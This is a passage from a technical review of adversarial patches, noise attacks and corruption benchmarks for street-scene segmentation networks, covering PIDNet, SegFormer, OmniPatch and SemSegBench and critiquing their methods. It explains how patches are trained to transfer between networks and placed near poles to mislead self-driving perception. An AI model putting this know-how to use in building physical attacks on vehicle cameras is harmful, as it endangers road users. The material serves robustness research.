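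The likely cause is the choice of weights. Xu and colleagues offer two weight files for each Cityscapes network, marked "val" and "test". Their training set-up for the test files uses the training and validation images together, as is normal before submitting results to the Cityscapes server. A network trained that way has seen all 500 validation images with their correct labels. Shekhar and colleagues took their weights from Xu and colleagues' code page but don't state which file they used, so this explanation is an inference, though it fits all three scores.

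If this is right, the comparison between PIDNet and the other networks is unfair, because familiar images can make a network look more robust, as may have happened with ICNet in the Pisa tests. The effect would be large, since PIDNet-S scores 77.9% under attack, within a point of what it should score on unfamiliar images with no attack.

The comparison among the three sizes is also less reliable, because the networks don't seem to have memorised the images equally. Their patch-free scores exceed the published ones by 8 points for PIDNet-S, 7 for PIDNet-M and 9 or 10 for PIDNet-L. PIDNet-M had the smallest gain and lost the most to its patch, so part of its apparent weakness may come from the weights used. Repeating the test with the "val" files would show whether it does, without retraining the networks.

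### Local and distant errors

Shekhar and colleagues also show label maps for four street images. The patch for PIDNet-L causes a large area in the middle of the road to be labeled as sidewalk. This error stays near the patch, as do the errors in ICNet and BiSeNet V1. In SegFormer, the "building" label spreads over sky and vegetation at the far left and top of the image, which the researchers attribute to self-attention.

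The pictures don't fully support their conclusion that errors stay local in convolutional networks. The patch barely hurt the three convolutional networks shown, and weak damage is likely to stay near its source anyway. BiSeNet V2, whose score fell even further than SegFormer's, is not shown. In the Pisa tests, patches that badly damaged BiSeNet V1 and PSPNet, both convolutional, caused errors in every class.

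### Patches made for one network and tried on another

The main purpose of the study was to measure transfer between networks, and there was practically none. Across the 42 pairings of a patch with a network it was not made for, the largest drop below the random-patch score was 0.23 points. In 13 of these pairings, the network scored slightly higher than with the random patch. Even among the three PIDNets, which share a design and a training recipe, a patch made for one barely affected the other two.

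Patches that are weak against their own network have little effect on others, but strong patches can also fail to transfer. The patches for BiSeNet V2 and SegFormer lowered their own networks' scores by more than 36 points and had no measurable effect on the other networks. They seem to exploit something particular to one set of weights. The EOT patches from Pisa transferred somewhat better, lowering DDRNet's score by up to nine points. They covered twice the area and had to work over a range of positions, which may have made them rely on more general weaknesses.

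The first attacks on segmentation had similar results. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) tested noise made for simple fully convolutional networks on two versions of DeepLab, a more powerful network. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, summarise the outcome as poor transfer between different structures.

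Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, tested whether attacks transfer between networks with the same architecture. They trained a network three times from different random starting weights, then made noise that forced one copy to output a label map depicting Hello Kitty. The noise succeeded on at least 96% of pixels in the copy it was made for but rarely worked on the others. Attacks did transfer between image classifiers that shared an architecture. However, forcing an unknown network to output one exact label map is much harder than causing any error.

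Gu and colleagues dropped that demand, and their attack transferred much better. They suspected that noise made for one network fails on another partly because segmentation networks process objects at several scales, so they randomly resized the image and its labels at every step of the attack. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, noise made for a PSPNet lowered the score of a DeepLabV3 with a deeper backbone from 80.6% to 39.0% without resizing and to 18.6% with it. They also found that noise made on ResNet backbones began to overfit after about five steps, becoming less harmful to other networks, while noise made on an older VGG backbone showed no overfitting even after 10,000 steps.

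*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) goes further by showing the source network only scattered rectangles of the image at each step, which stops the noise from relying on one network's use of context. On Cityscapes, noise made for a simple network with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered the score of a DeepLabV3+ by about 61 points, from 64%. Noise made on an FCN with the lighter MobileNet backbone lowered the ResNet-50 version's score by 51 points, while noise made on the ResNet-50 version lowered the MobileNet version's score by 44, so the lighter network was not the easier target.

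All these attacks change every pixel slightly, so they disturb each region of the image directly. A patch has to affect distant regions through the context module, which differs between networks. Strong transfer of whole-image noise is therefore a poor guide to what a printed patch could do, though the same techniques may still help an attacker make one.

### A patch trained on two networks at once

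In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) applied some of these techniques to a patch. They optimised one pattern on SegFormer and PIDNet-S, and tested it on PIDNet-M, PIDNet-L and both versions of BiSeNet without using those networks' weights. This is the later study that reported patch-free scores for PIDNet.

The training has two stages, adapted from *TranSegPGD*, a whole-image attack by Jia, Gu and colleagues (2023). The first ten passes use SegFormer alone, on the theory that transformers are easier to disrupt with a patch. The next ten use both networks and give more weight to pixels whose class probabilities the patch changes more than average. The idea is that errors at these pixels are more likely to carry over to other networks.

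Training a patch on two networks can produce conflicting gradients. For example, brightening one value in the patch might raise SegFormer's loss by 3 and lower PIDNet-S's by 2. The summed loss rises by 1, so training would brighten the value even though this weakens the attack on PIDNet-S. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore add a term that encourages the two gradients to align, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Adding this term lowered PIDNet-L's score under attack from 0.787 to 0.753. Further terms draw SegFormer's attention to the patch, break up object boundaries and keep the pattern smooth, while EOT varies the patch's scale, rotation and position.

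The text describes the first stage as favouring pixels that SegFormer still labels correctly, but the formula and the settings in the appendix give those pixels a weight of 0.3 and the already mislabelled ones 0.7. Either the description or the published setting appears to be wrong.

The patch is again 200 by 200 pixels, but its position depends on the image. For each pixel, the method calculates SegFormer's uncertainty as

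H = −(1/log 19) × Σ p log p

summed over the 19 classes. H is 0 when the network is certain, 1 when it finds every class equally likely, and 0.24 when it is split evenly between two. Poles had the highest average, so the method centres the patch on or next to a pole, choosing at random from the most uncertain fifth of the possible positions.

### Placement or training?

For comparison, Aggarwal and colleagues used the PIDNet-S patch made by Shekhar and colleagues, which sits in the centre. Their headline result therefore changes the training and the position together. An appendix partly separates them by also giving scores for OmniPatch in the centre:

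| Network | Random patch | PIDNet-S patch, centre | OmniPatch, centre | OmniPatch, uncertain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S (source) | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.829 | 0.730 |
| SegFormer (source) | 0.743 | not tested | 0.731 | 0.678 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.739 |
| PIDNet-L | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.855 | 0.753 |
| BiSeNet V1 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.669 | 0.641 |
| BiSeNet V2 | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.641 | 0.604 |

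In the centre, OmniPatch lowers the scores of the four unseen networks by about four points each, while the older patch has almost no effect. The improvement comes from the training and shows that a patch can transfer between segmentation networks of different designs. The trade-off is that OmniPatch harms PIDNet-S less in the centre than the patch made for PIDNet-S alone.

Moving the patch to a pole lowers mIoU by another eight to ten points for PIDNet-M and PIDNet-L and by about three or four for the BiSeNets. It is unclear how much of this is due to the pattern. Four of the five random-patch scores for the convolutional networks match those of Shekhar and colleagues to within 0.0001, so the random patch was almost certainly in the centre too. Any square placed over a pole may also hide or disturb nearby signs, traffic lights and people, which weigh heavily in mIoU for their size. Hiding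 the poles themselves could lower mIoU by at most 5.3 points, because they account for a nineteenth of the score. Separating the effect of the pattern from that of the position would require a random patch in the same uncertain regions.

The SegFormer results fit badly with the theory behind OmniPatch. In the centre, the patch lowers SegFormer's score by only 1.2 points, the smallest drop for any network, although SegFormer is one of the two networks it was trained on. The patch that Shekhar and colleagues made for SegFormer lowered its score by 36 points. Aggarwal and colleagues had to shrink SegFormer's input to three quarters of its size to save memory, which may have weakened the attack. The doubtful weighting in the first stage could also have weakened it.

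DSG IIT Roorkee's *TransPatch*, an earlier version of OmniPatch from the same student group, already combined the two-stage training with placement on poles. It lowered PIDNet-L's score from 0.900 to 0.845 and BiSeNet V2's from 0.685 to 0.653, much smaller drops than OmniPatch caused. Its example settings use a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, less than a quarter of OmniPatch's area, so better training may not be the only reason OmniPatch did more damage.

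Nobody has printed OmniPatch, and Aggarwal and colleagues say that physical tests are still needed. The digital patch keeps the same size in pixels at any distance, which a real poster could not do, though a lamp post is a plausible place for one. With the CARLA camera described earlier, a square 200 pixels wide at 20 metres would be a board almost four metres across.

OmniPatch gives a second comparison of the PIDNet sizes. With the patch in the centre, the small, medium and large networks lose 3.6, 4.2 and 4.5 points, and with it near poles they lose 13.5, 12.3 and 14.7. PIDNet-S does not lose the most in either position, even though the patch was trained on it. The weights probably have the same fault as before, since the patch-free scores are just as high. The largest PIDNet runs at a third of the speed of the smallest, yet in both studies the sizes differ by only a few points and in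 no consistent order. By contrast, BiSeNet V1 and V2 differ by more than 30 points under their own patches.

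## Damage confined to one part of the image

A single score for a whole image can't show whether a network fails only where the image is damaged or elsewhere too. In the first Pisa experiments, most of the apparent drop in ICNet's score with a large random patch came from the pixels the patch covered. Low sun or a dirty lens can also spoil part of an image, though neither is designed to cause errors.

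Another group at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, including three of the researchers behind the earlier patches, scored networks separately on the damaged and intact parts of each image. In *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025) tested 14 networks on the Cityscapes validation images. They damaged part of each image with ordinary corruption, such as noise or snow, or, in separate tests, with noise optimised to mislead the network.

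### Scoring inside and outside the damage

A mask M marks the damaged pixels with 1 and the others with 0. The two main scores are

A_in = correct pixels with M = 1 / all pixels with M = 1

A_out = correct pixels with M = 0 / all pixels with M = 0

A_in measures how well a network copes with damaged pixels, perhaps with help from the intact ones around them. A_out measures how far the damage spreads. A third measure, the relative corruption error (RCE), is the share of a region's clean accuracy that the network loses:

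RCE = (A_clean − A_damaged) / A_clean

Suppose 20 of an image's 100 pixels are damaged, and two networks each label 72 pixels correctly. The first gets all 20 damaged pixels wrong and 72 of the 80 intact pixels right, so its A_in is 0% and its A_out is 90%. The second gets 16 of the damaged pixels and 56 of the intact ones right, so its A_in is 80% and its A_out is 70%. If both labelled 76 of the 80 intact pixels correctly before the damage, their clean accuracy on those pixels was 95%. The RCE outside the damage is 5% for the first network and 26% for the second, although both have an overall accuracy of 72%.

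These formulas weight every pixel equally, but the published scores probably don't. Good networks label well over 90% of Cityscapes pixels correctly, whereas the clean scores here run from 71% to 83%. Averaging accuracy over classes would explain the lower figures, and the clean score is also labelled "MAcc" in the results table, a common abbreviation for that average.

### Noise, snow and brightness

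To test natural corruptions, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues divided each image into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels and corrupted each tile with probability one half. They averaged the results over five runs, using the same random choices for every network. Their software also offers blur and other corruptions from a standard set, but the paper reports results only for brightness changes, synthetic snow and Gaussian noise, which adds a random value to each pixel.

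The table gives A_in / A_out in percent at the middle severity. Networks marked "yes" have a published speed of at least 30 frames per second on Cityscapes at the input sizes listed earlier.

| Network | Real-time | Clean | Brightness | Snow | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiSeNet V1, Xception39 | yes | 70.6 | 47.0 / 61.4 | 22.1 / 51.4 | 20.4 / 50.9 |
| BiSeNet V1, ResNet-18 | yes | 78.0 | 59.5 / 71.5 | 24.7 / 64.2 | 42.4 / 67.6 |
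| BiSeNet V1, ResNet-101 | no rate given | 82.3 | 63.7 / 77.3 | 20.8 / 68.2 | 35.8 / 74.3 |
| DDRNet-23-slim | yes | 80.8 | 61.4 / 73.0 | 25.4 / 63.5 | 32.9 / 64.4 |
| DDRNet-23 | yes | 83.2 | 64.7 / 76.4 | 22.5 / 67.4 | 27.3 / 67.9 |
| ICNet | yes | 72.7 | 50.3 / 64.0 | 22.7 / 48.1 | 37.5 / 58.1 |
| PIDNet-S | yes | 80.0 | 61.7 / 73.4 | 22.3 / 63.9 | 34.3 / 66.2 |
| PIDNet-M | yes | 80.6 | 62.9 / 75.2 | 28.1 / 69.6 | 27.3 / 68.8 |
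| PIDNet-L | yes | 82.1 | 60.9 / 76.7 | 24.9 / 69.3 | 36.4 / 71.7 |
| PSPNet | no | 81.6 | 60.5 / 74.5 | 14.6 / 63.6 | 35.3 / 70.9 |
| DeepLabV3, MobileNet | no | 76.7 | 66.6 / 72.3 | 32.1 / 63.9 | 36.3 / 64.4 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet | no | 80.6 | 71.7 / 75.7 | 29.2 / 68.4 | 40.3 / 67.6 |
| SegFormer-B0 | no | 79.3 | 67.6 / 76.4 | 26.5 / 70.9 | 54.0 / 74.8 |
| SegFormer-B1 | no | 80.9 | 70.2 / 79.1 | 27.9 / 75.4 | 60.2 / 79.1 |

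The two SegFormers, the only transformers in the test, handle noise much better than the convolutional networks. Inside the noisy tiles, SegFormer-B1 scores 60.2%, while the best convolutional network scores 42.4%. But when the tiles are altered with snow or brightness, DeepLabV3, an accurate convolutional network, does best inside them.

SegFormer-B1 scores highest on the intact tiles under all three corruptions. At the highest noise level, it still scores 77.7% there, only 3.2 points below its clean score, while the convolutional networks lose between 12 and 27 points.

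The researchers credit global attention, which can draw on features from the clean parts of the image. A whole-image average weights every position equally, so if half the image is noisy, half of its inputs come from noisy positions.

### Several attacks on one region

The adversarial tests use a square of 100 by 100 or 200 by 200 pixels in the centre of the image. The attacker adds noise that changes each pixel in the square by at most ε, which is 16/255 or 32/255 (6% or 13% of the brightness range). The tests score only the pixels outside the square, because nearly every network fails completely inside it.

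Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues argue that a single attack underestimates how many pixels are vulnerable, because noise that changes one pixel's label may not change another's. In one example, they made separate noise patterns to attack road, sky and car, and each had a different effect. An attack on all the classes together gave nearly the same result as the attack on road, perhaps because road fills so much of the image. In another example, they attacked only car pixels. The first attack changed the labels of some, and further attacks on the rest changed more.

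Their *region-aware multi-attack analysis* turns this into a procedure:

1. Run the network on the clean image and list the pixels it labels correctly.
2. Optimise noise in the square to make the network mislabel the pixels on the list.
3. Record the wrong label for every listed pixel that the noise fooled, and remove those pixels from the list.
4. Start a new attack on the same square, aimed only at the pixels still on the list.
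5. After the last attack, combine all the recorded errors into one label map and score it.

The main tests use three attacks with 50 optimisation steps each. The split loss from the earlier Pisa work also focuses on pixels that are still classified correctly, but it requires a single pattern to produce all the errors. In these tests, a pixel fooled by the first attack counts as wrong even if the second attack does not fool it.

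Suppose 100 pixels outside the square start out correct. The first attack causes errors in 60 of them, the second in 25 of the other 40, and the third in 10 of the last 15. The combined map has 5 correct pixels, although the first attack caused only 60 errors and the later ones may have caused fewer. The score therefore measures how many pixels the attacker can change with at least one noise pattern in the square, and there may be no single image that produces the combined map.

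*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) combines attacks more realistically. It calculates worst-case pixel accuracy using the single most harmful attack for each image, so an attacker could produce every result it scores.

### Results under attack

The table shows accuracy outside a 200-pixel square for four of the networks after three attacks, with the share of clean accuracy that remains.

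| Network | Real-time | Clean | ε = 16/255 | Remaining | ε = 32/255 | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3, ResNet | no | 0.73 | 0.43 | 59% | 0.37 | 51% |
| DDRNet-23-slim | yes | 0.72 | 0.24 | 33% | 0.14 | 19% |
| PSPNet | no | 0.75 | 0.11 | 15% | 0.06 | 8% |
| SegFormer-B1 | no | 0.74 | 0.10 | 14% | 0.05 | 7% |

SegFormer-B1, which ranked first under noise, ranks last here. Even a 100-pixel square reduces its accuracy from 0.73 to 0.25 at the lower ε and to 0.17 at the higher one. Clean scores are seven to nine points lower than in the natural tests, for reasons the paper doesn't explain, so the two sets of scores are best compared as shares of clean accuracy.

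With a 200-pixel square and ε at 16/255, one attack removes about 60% of the SegFormers' accuracy, and five combined attacks remove about 95%. More optimisation steps also increase the damage, so DeepLabV3's 0.43 is unlikely to be its worst case. The researchers consider 50 steps enough for comparing networks, but earlier experiments showed that a stronger search can change their ranking.

The position of the square matters little for the SegFormers, whose errors stay close to the worst case when it moves from the centre to the bottom-left corner. Most convolutional networks vary more, but the RCE changes by only about 0.06 for PSPNet and 0.05 for BiSeNet with ResNet-101. Roadside posters usually appear away from the centre of the view, but this would give networks like these little protection.

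### Transformers and convolutional networks

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues mainly conclude that transformers resist natural local damage better than convolutional networks do, but adversarial local damage worse. PSPNet is an exception, since it is convolutional but does no better than SegFormer-B1 under attack. BiSeNet V2, also convolutional, did worse than SegFormer in tests by Shekhar and colleagues. Marchiori Pietrosanti's group attributes PSPNet's weakness to attention mechanisms, among which it counts pyramid pooling, but pooling doesn't compare positions with each other. The group attributes DeepLabV3's strength to the limited reach of convolutions. That can't be the full explanation, because DeepLabV3 also averages features over the whole image.

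The benchmark also can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training, because its networks were trained with different recipes. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) separated the two for image classifiers in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* by pairing transformers with convolutional networks of similar size and training both in the same way. They divided each image into 196 small squares, damaged some of them, and measured the fooling rate, which is the share of images the network had classified correctly but got wrong after the damage.

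| Damage | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | DeiT-small (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption, 96 squares | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| Natural corruption, all 196 squares | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| Adversarial, 1 square | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| Adversarial, 2 squares | 59.3% | 95.4% |

A smaller pair of networks showed the same contrast. In maps of the transformer's attention, naturally corrupted squares received little weight, while adversarial ones drew attention away from the object. Selective attention would therefore help against accidental damage but hurt against deliberate damage. This makes the Cityscapes result more believable, although these networks were classifiers, which give one label per image and don't have to label pixels far from the damage.

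The contrast may not apply equally to every transformer. SegFormer uses global attention, and Yuan and colleagues found that attackers had less control when attention was limited to nearby positions.

Gu, Tresp and Qin made classifiers more resistant to adversarial patches by smoothing the attention weights, which stops one square from dominating. But smoothing could also make it harder for the network to give very little weight to a naturally damaged square.

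### Combining two networks

To get both kinds of robustness, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues run a convolutional network and a SegFormer side by side and average their class probabilities:

g = γ × f₁ + (1 − γ) × f₂

where f₁ is the convolutional network, f₂ the SegFormer, and γ the weight on f₁. Suppose an attack makes the SegFormer give a road pixel a probability of 0.05 for road and 0.95 for sidewalk, while the convolutional network still gives 0.9 and 0.1. With γ = 0.6, road gets 0.56 and the label stays correct. With γ = 0.4, road gets 0.39 and the label becomes sidewalk.

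The group paired SegFormer-B0 and B1 with both DeepLabV3 networks, DDRNet-23 and BiSeNet (ResNet-101). They ran five attacks directly on the combined network, which is much fairer than reusing noise made for one member. At some weights, such as γ = 0.4, the combination kept most of the convolutional network's resistance to attack and made far fewer errors under natural noise. DeepLabV3 gave the best balance between the two. Accuracy on clean images did not fall, and at well-chosen weights it was higher than the better member's.

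It is unclear which network gets the larger weight in this result. According to the text, raising γ makes the combination better against natural corruption and worse against attacks, but in the formula a higher γ gives more weight to the convolutional network, which should have the opposite effect. Anyone copying the method would need to find the right weight by testing.

The natural test for these pairs used only Gaussian noise and counted only the damaged tiles, where SegFormer's lead is largest. The gain under snow would probably be smaller. The paper also gives no running times. At its published speed, SegFormer-B0 alone takes about 66 milliseconds to process a full-size image, twice the time available at 30 frames a second.

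### From added noise to a poster

This attack and a printed poster both change a limited area and are meant to cause errors outside it, but their other constraints are nearly opposite. The attack may change each pixel only slightly, but its noise can be fitted to one stored image. A poster can use any colour its printer can produce and covers whatever is behind it, but the same pattern has to work in every frame as the car moves. The benchmark's figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the errors a poster could cause.

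The combined score is even less representative of a poster, because a poster shows only one pattern at a time. For the SegFormers, the 60% loss from a single attack is more relevant, but even that attack could use new noise for each image. Shrestha and colleagues found that decals made for one image did several times more damage than a decal made for all the images.

A network can perform well despite unoptimised damage such as snow, noise and random posters, yet fail badly against an optimised pattern. A manufacturer that tests its cameras only with dirt and bad weather would therefore learn little about their resistance to attack, and might even choose the more vulnerable network.

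### Fast and slow networks

The paper describes all 14 networks as practical for many real-time uses, although PSPNet is far too slow for that. The table below groups them by published speed for a rough comparison. It shows the average share of accuracy on clean images that each group keeps inside / outside the corrupted tiles at the middle severity, calculated from the scores above.

| Group | Brightness | Snow | Noise |
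|---|---|---|---|
| 8 real-time convolutional networks | 74% / 91% | 31% / 79% | 41% / 82% |
| 4 other convolutional networks | 82% / 93% | 30% / 82% | 46% / 86% |
| 2 SegFormers | 86% / 97% | 34% / 91% | 71% / 96% |

The real-time networks do slightly worse than the other convolutional networks in five of the six comparisons, but the gap is never more than eight points. Under noise, the SegFormers lead the slower convolutional networks by 25 points inside the tiles, so the type of network matters much more than speed in that test.

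Larger versions of the same network do not always perform better under noise. Outside the noisy tiles, PIDNet-S keeps 83% of its accuracy, PIDNet-M 85% and PIDNet-L 87%, but at the highest noise level the figures are 66%, 80% and 77%. Inside the tiles at the middle level, DDRNet-23-slim scores 32.9%, while the larger and slower DDRNet-23 scores 27.3%.

The PIDNet comparison may be more reliable here than in the patch tests by Shekhar and colleagues, where the networks had probably trained on the test images, because this test may have used different weights. PIDNet's accuracy on clean images, averaged over classes, is only 80% to 82% here, while the weights in the patch tests scored 87% mIoU. Class-averaged accuracy can't be lower than mIoU on the same predictions, so those weights should reach at least 87% here too, unless the smaller images in this test lowered their scores.

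DDRNet-23-slim, the only real-time network in the table, keeps 33% of its accuracy under attack at the lower ε. That is more than twice as much as PSPNet or SegFormer-B1 but well short of DeepLabV3's 59%. If the comparison had included only one of these slow networks, speed could have looked like an advantage or a weakness, depending on which one.

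## Accuracy, size and robustness across 76 models

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), from a group at the University of Mannheim, provides the larger sample needed to compare fast and slow networks fairly. Its segmentation half, SemSegBench, covers 76 trained models, three white-box attacks and 15 kinds of image corruption.

The benchmark counts a network trained on two datasets as two models, so the 76 models represent fewer than 76 designs. It lists 29 combinations of architecture and backbone, including PSPNet, DeepLabV3, all six sizes of SegFormer, and InternImage, a large recent backbone. It omits the real-time networks ICNet, BiSeNet, DDRNet and PIDNet. The results can therefore show whether robustness is correlated with accuracy and size, but they provide little direct evidence about speed.

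Each model gets two worst-case scores. The reliability measure is its lowest mIoU under any of the three attacks, and the generalisation ability measure is its lowest mIoU under any of the corruptions at severity 3 out of 5. The reliability measure uses each attack's mIoU over the whole dataset, so an attacker who picked the most damaging attack for each image could do more damage than the measure suggests.

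### How large the noise may be

All three attacks add noise to the whole image, with new noise for each image. A limit keeps the noise small, and there are two usual ways to measure its size:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)

where δᵢ is the change to one colour value of one pixel. The ℓ∞ size is the largest single change. The ℓ₂ size adds up all the changes, so an attacker can make a few large ones or many tiny ones. If the noise changes four values by 3, −4, 0 and 0, its ℓ∞ size is 4 and its ℓ₂ size is 5.

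SemSegBench sets the ℓ∞ limit at 8 brightness levels out of 255. It gives the ℓ₂ limit as 64 without a unit, but this is probably also in levels, because its settings list the ℓ∞ limit as just 8. If so, the ℓ₂ attack is far weaker. An image of 512 by 1024 pixels has about 1.57 million colour values, and changing them all by 8 levels, as the ℓ∞ limit allows, gives an ℓ₂ size of about 10,000. An ℓ₂ limit of 64 allows a change of 8 levels in only 64 values, or a twentieth of a level in all of them.

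Projected gradient descent (PGD), the simplest of the attacks, follows the gradient of the loss as patch optimisation does, but pulls the noise back whenever it exceeds the limit. The benchmark uses 20 steps. SegPGD also weights correctly and wrongly classified pixels differently, much like the split loss from Pisa.

CosPGD weights each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. With two classes, a pixel gets a weight of 0.99 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 if the model gives it 0.1. Pixels that the model already misclassifies therefore have little influence on the attack.

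### Accuracy and size under attack

Under the ℓ∞ limit, CosPGD brings almost every model close to 0% mIoU. This shows that ordinary training gives very little protection. The test is also useless for ranking models, because a small network and a large one that both score zero could still differ in their robustness to a weaker attack.

The ℓ₂ attacks allow more comparison between models. On ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes, SemSegBench finds a strong correlation between clean accuracy and reliability. SegFormer and InternImage remain somewhat reliable with large backbones. However, reliability on ADE20K correlates only weakly with reliability on Cityscapes, so these results are a rough guide to street scenes.

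Part of the link with accuracy may also come from how the benchmark scores models. It reports each model's mIoU under attack, not the share of its original mIoU that it keeps. If an attack halved every model's mIoU, the most accurate model would still look the most reliable.

The number of parameters correlates moderately with clean accuracy and more weakly with robustness. This is partly consistent with the results of Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that networks with few parameters were the most vulnerable, which would be a problem for the small networks that suit a car's computer. Arnab and colleagues compared two lightweight networks, E-Net (1.5 megabytes) and ICNet (30 megabytes), with Dilated-Net (513 megabytes) on half-size Cityscapes images. The attacks affected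 all three similarly, except that Dilated-Net was more robust to single-step attacks that changed pixels by at least four levels.

Neither the largest network in their study nor the most accurate one, PSPNet, was the most robust. Adding Dilated-Net's context module raised its clean accuracy but made it slightly less robust. However, these networks differ in much more than size, and the iterative attacks ran for only five steps when pixel values could change by at most four levels. Their broader point that design matters more than parameter count has held up, although newer results suggest that a larger version of some designs may still be more robust.

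### When the attack is too weak

SemSegBench uses Mask2Former as an example of why size isn't enough. This network predicts a set of masks, each with one class, instead of classifying every pixel separately. It has far fewer parameters than InternImage but seemed more robust under both limits.

The appendix undermines this example. SegPGD and CosPGD need a separate loss for each pixel, which Mask2Former doesn't provide, so only PGD could attack it. Its "worst case" therefore reflects one attack, while most other models faced three. When the researchers ran PGD on ADE20K with 40 steps and a limit of two levels, Mask2Former fell to 0.35% mIoU, compared with 3.8% for SegFormer-B1. They conclude that Mask2Former is "merely harder to attack".

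Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, give a more dramatic example. They tested two PSPNets that other researchers had hardened by including attacked images in the training. With noise of up to 3% of the brightness range on Cityscapes, the results were:

| Network | Clean | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | CIRA+, 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
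| Ordinary PSPNet | 74.6% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, standard method | 69.0% | 25.8% | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Hardened, DDC-AT method | 71.7% | 28.7% | 14.3% | 0.5% |

After six steps of PGD, the hardened networks look much more robust than the ordinary one. More steps roughly halve their scores, and CIRA+ removes nearly all the rest. CIRA+ attacks the final labels and the backbone's features at the same time, pushing the features in a random direction. The hardened networks had very little real protection, and the six-step attack seems to have failed because their gradients were misleading, a problem called gradient masking.

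The Mannheim group considers 20 steps enough, especially for comparing models. That may be enough for ordinary networks, which fail almost at once, but the hardened PSPNets show that a ranking can depend on the attack. Halmosi and Jelasity recommend using several attacks that work in different ways, and they score each image by the most harmful one.

### Are transformers better with corruption?

SemSegBench finds that models with transformer backbones do significantly better under corruption than those with convolutional ones. DeepLabV3 generalises poorly. InternImage does best overall but still loses a good deal of accuracy.

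However, the division into two groups is questionable. The paper's text cites InternImage as a transformer backbone, although it is built on deformable convolutions, which learn where to sample the feature map. If the analysis groups it the same way, one of the best results credited to transformers comes from a convolutional network. Most of the other convolutional backbones in the benchmark are ResNets, a much older design, so the comparison is partly between newer and older networks.

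Other studies suggest that the age of the architecture matters. de Jorge (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, tested Cityscapes-trained models on street images increasingly different from Cityscapes. Recent transformers and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, were all far more robust than the ResNet baselines. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that, on Cityscapes images with 16 kinds of corruption, the smallest ConvNeXt keeps 69% of its clean mIoU, compared with 51% for DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone and 74% for SegFormer-B2, which has a slightly smaller encoder than ConvNeXt. In this comparison, the newer convolutional network closes most of the gap between the ResNet model and SegFormer-B2, but the transformer is still ahead.

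### Small and large versions of one network

SemSegBench shows its Cityscapes results only as scatter plots, which indicate a weak tendency for larger models to cope better with most corruptions. The figures in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* allow a closer look at SegFormer:

| Version | Encoder parameters | Clean mIoU | Corrupted mIoU | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 3.4 million | 76.2% | 48.8% | 64% |
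| B1 | 13.1 million | 78.4% | 52.7% | 67% |
| B2 | 24.2 million | 81.0% | 59.6% | 74% |
| B5 | 81.4 million | 82.4% | 65.8% | 80% |

Both the corrupted score and the share kept rise at every step. B0 is about six times as fast as B5 at their published speeds, so here the smaller, faster network is clearly less robust, at least to corruption. The clean scores differ by only six points while the corrupted ones differ by 17, so comparing only clean scores would understate B0's disadvantage under corruption.

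Size still matters less than design. B0 keeps a larger share than DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101, whose encoder is 14 times as large. In *Representation Separation for Semantic Segmentation with Vision Transformers* (2022), a plain vision transformer keeps a larger share than B5, although their encoders are about the same size.

Training can make up some of the loss. *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers* (2024) reports that its method raises B0's corrupted score from 49.2% to 56.3% and lowers its clean score by 0.7 points. PixMix, an existing way of altering the training images, reaches 56.7%. With either method, B0 keeps about as large a share of its clean score as the ordinary B2. Both methods change the training, not the network's size, so they shouldn't make it slower.

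An earlier study, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019), found a similar pattern among convolutional networks. Kamann and Rother trained DeepLabV3+ with six backbones and tested them on 19 kinds of corruption. More accurate backbones were usually more robust. Averaged over the 16 standard corruptions, the lightweight MobileNetV2 kept 44% of its clean mIoU and the much heavier Xception-71 kept 55%.

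The pattern is less clear outside the DeepLabV3+ family. PSPNet is almost seven points more accurate than DeepLabV3+ with MobileNetV2 on clean images, yet it also keeps just 44% of its accuracy on corrupted ones. ICNet keeps about the same share as PSPNet on average, but it keeps 52% under JPEG compression, where PSPNet keeps only 27%, and 62% under changes in brightness, where PSPNet keeps 77%. A model's average may therefore not show how well it handles the corruption that matters most for a particular camera.

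Kamann and Rother also changed one part of DeepLabV3+ at a time and retrained it, a controlled test that is missing for patches. Replacing its multi-scale module with one optimised for clean accuracy by automatic search raised the clean score from 78.6% to 78.8%, but lowered the score under Gaussian noise from 14.9% to 7.3%. Adding global average pooling, which many real-time networks use for context, lowered the score under Gaussian noise to 9.7% but raised it under frosted-glass blur from 52.0% to 55.9%.

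### Artificial and real bad weather

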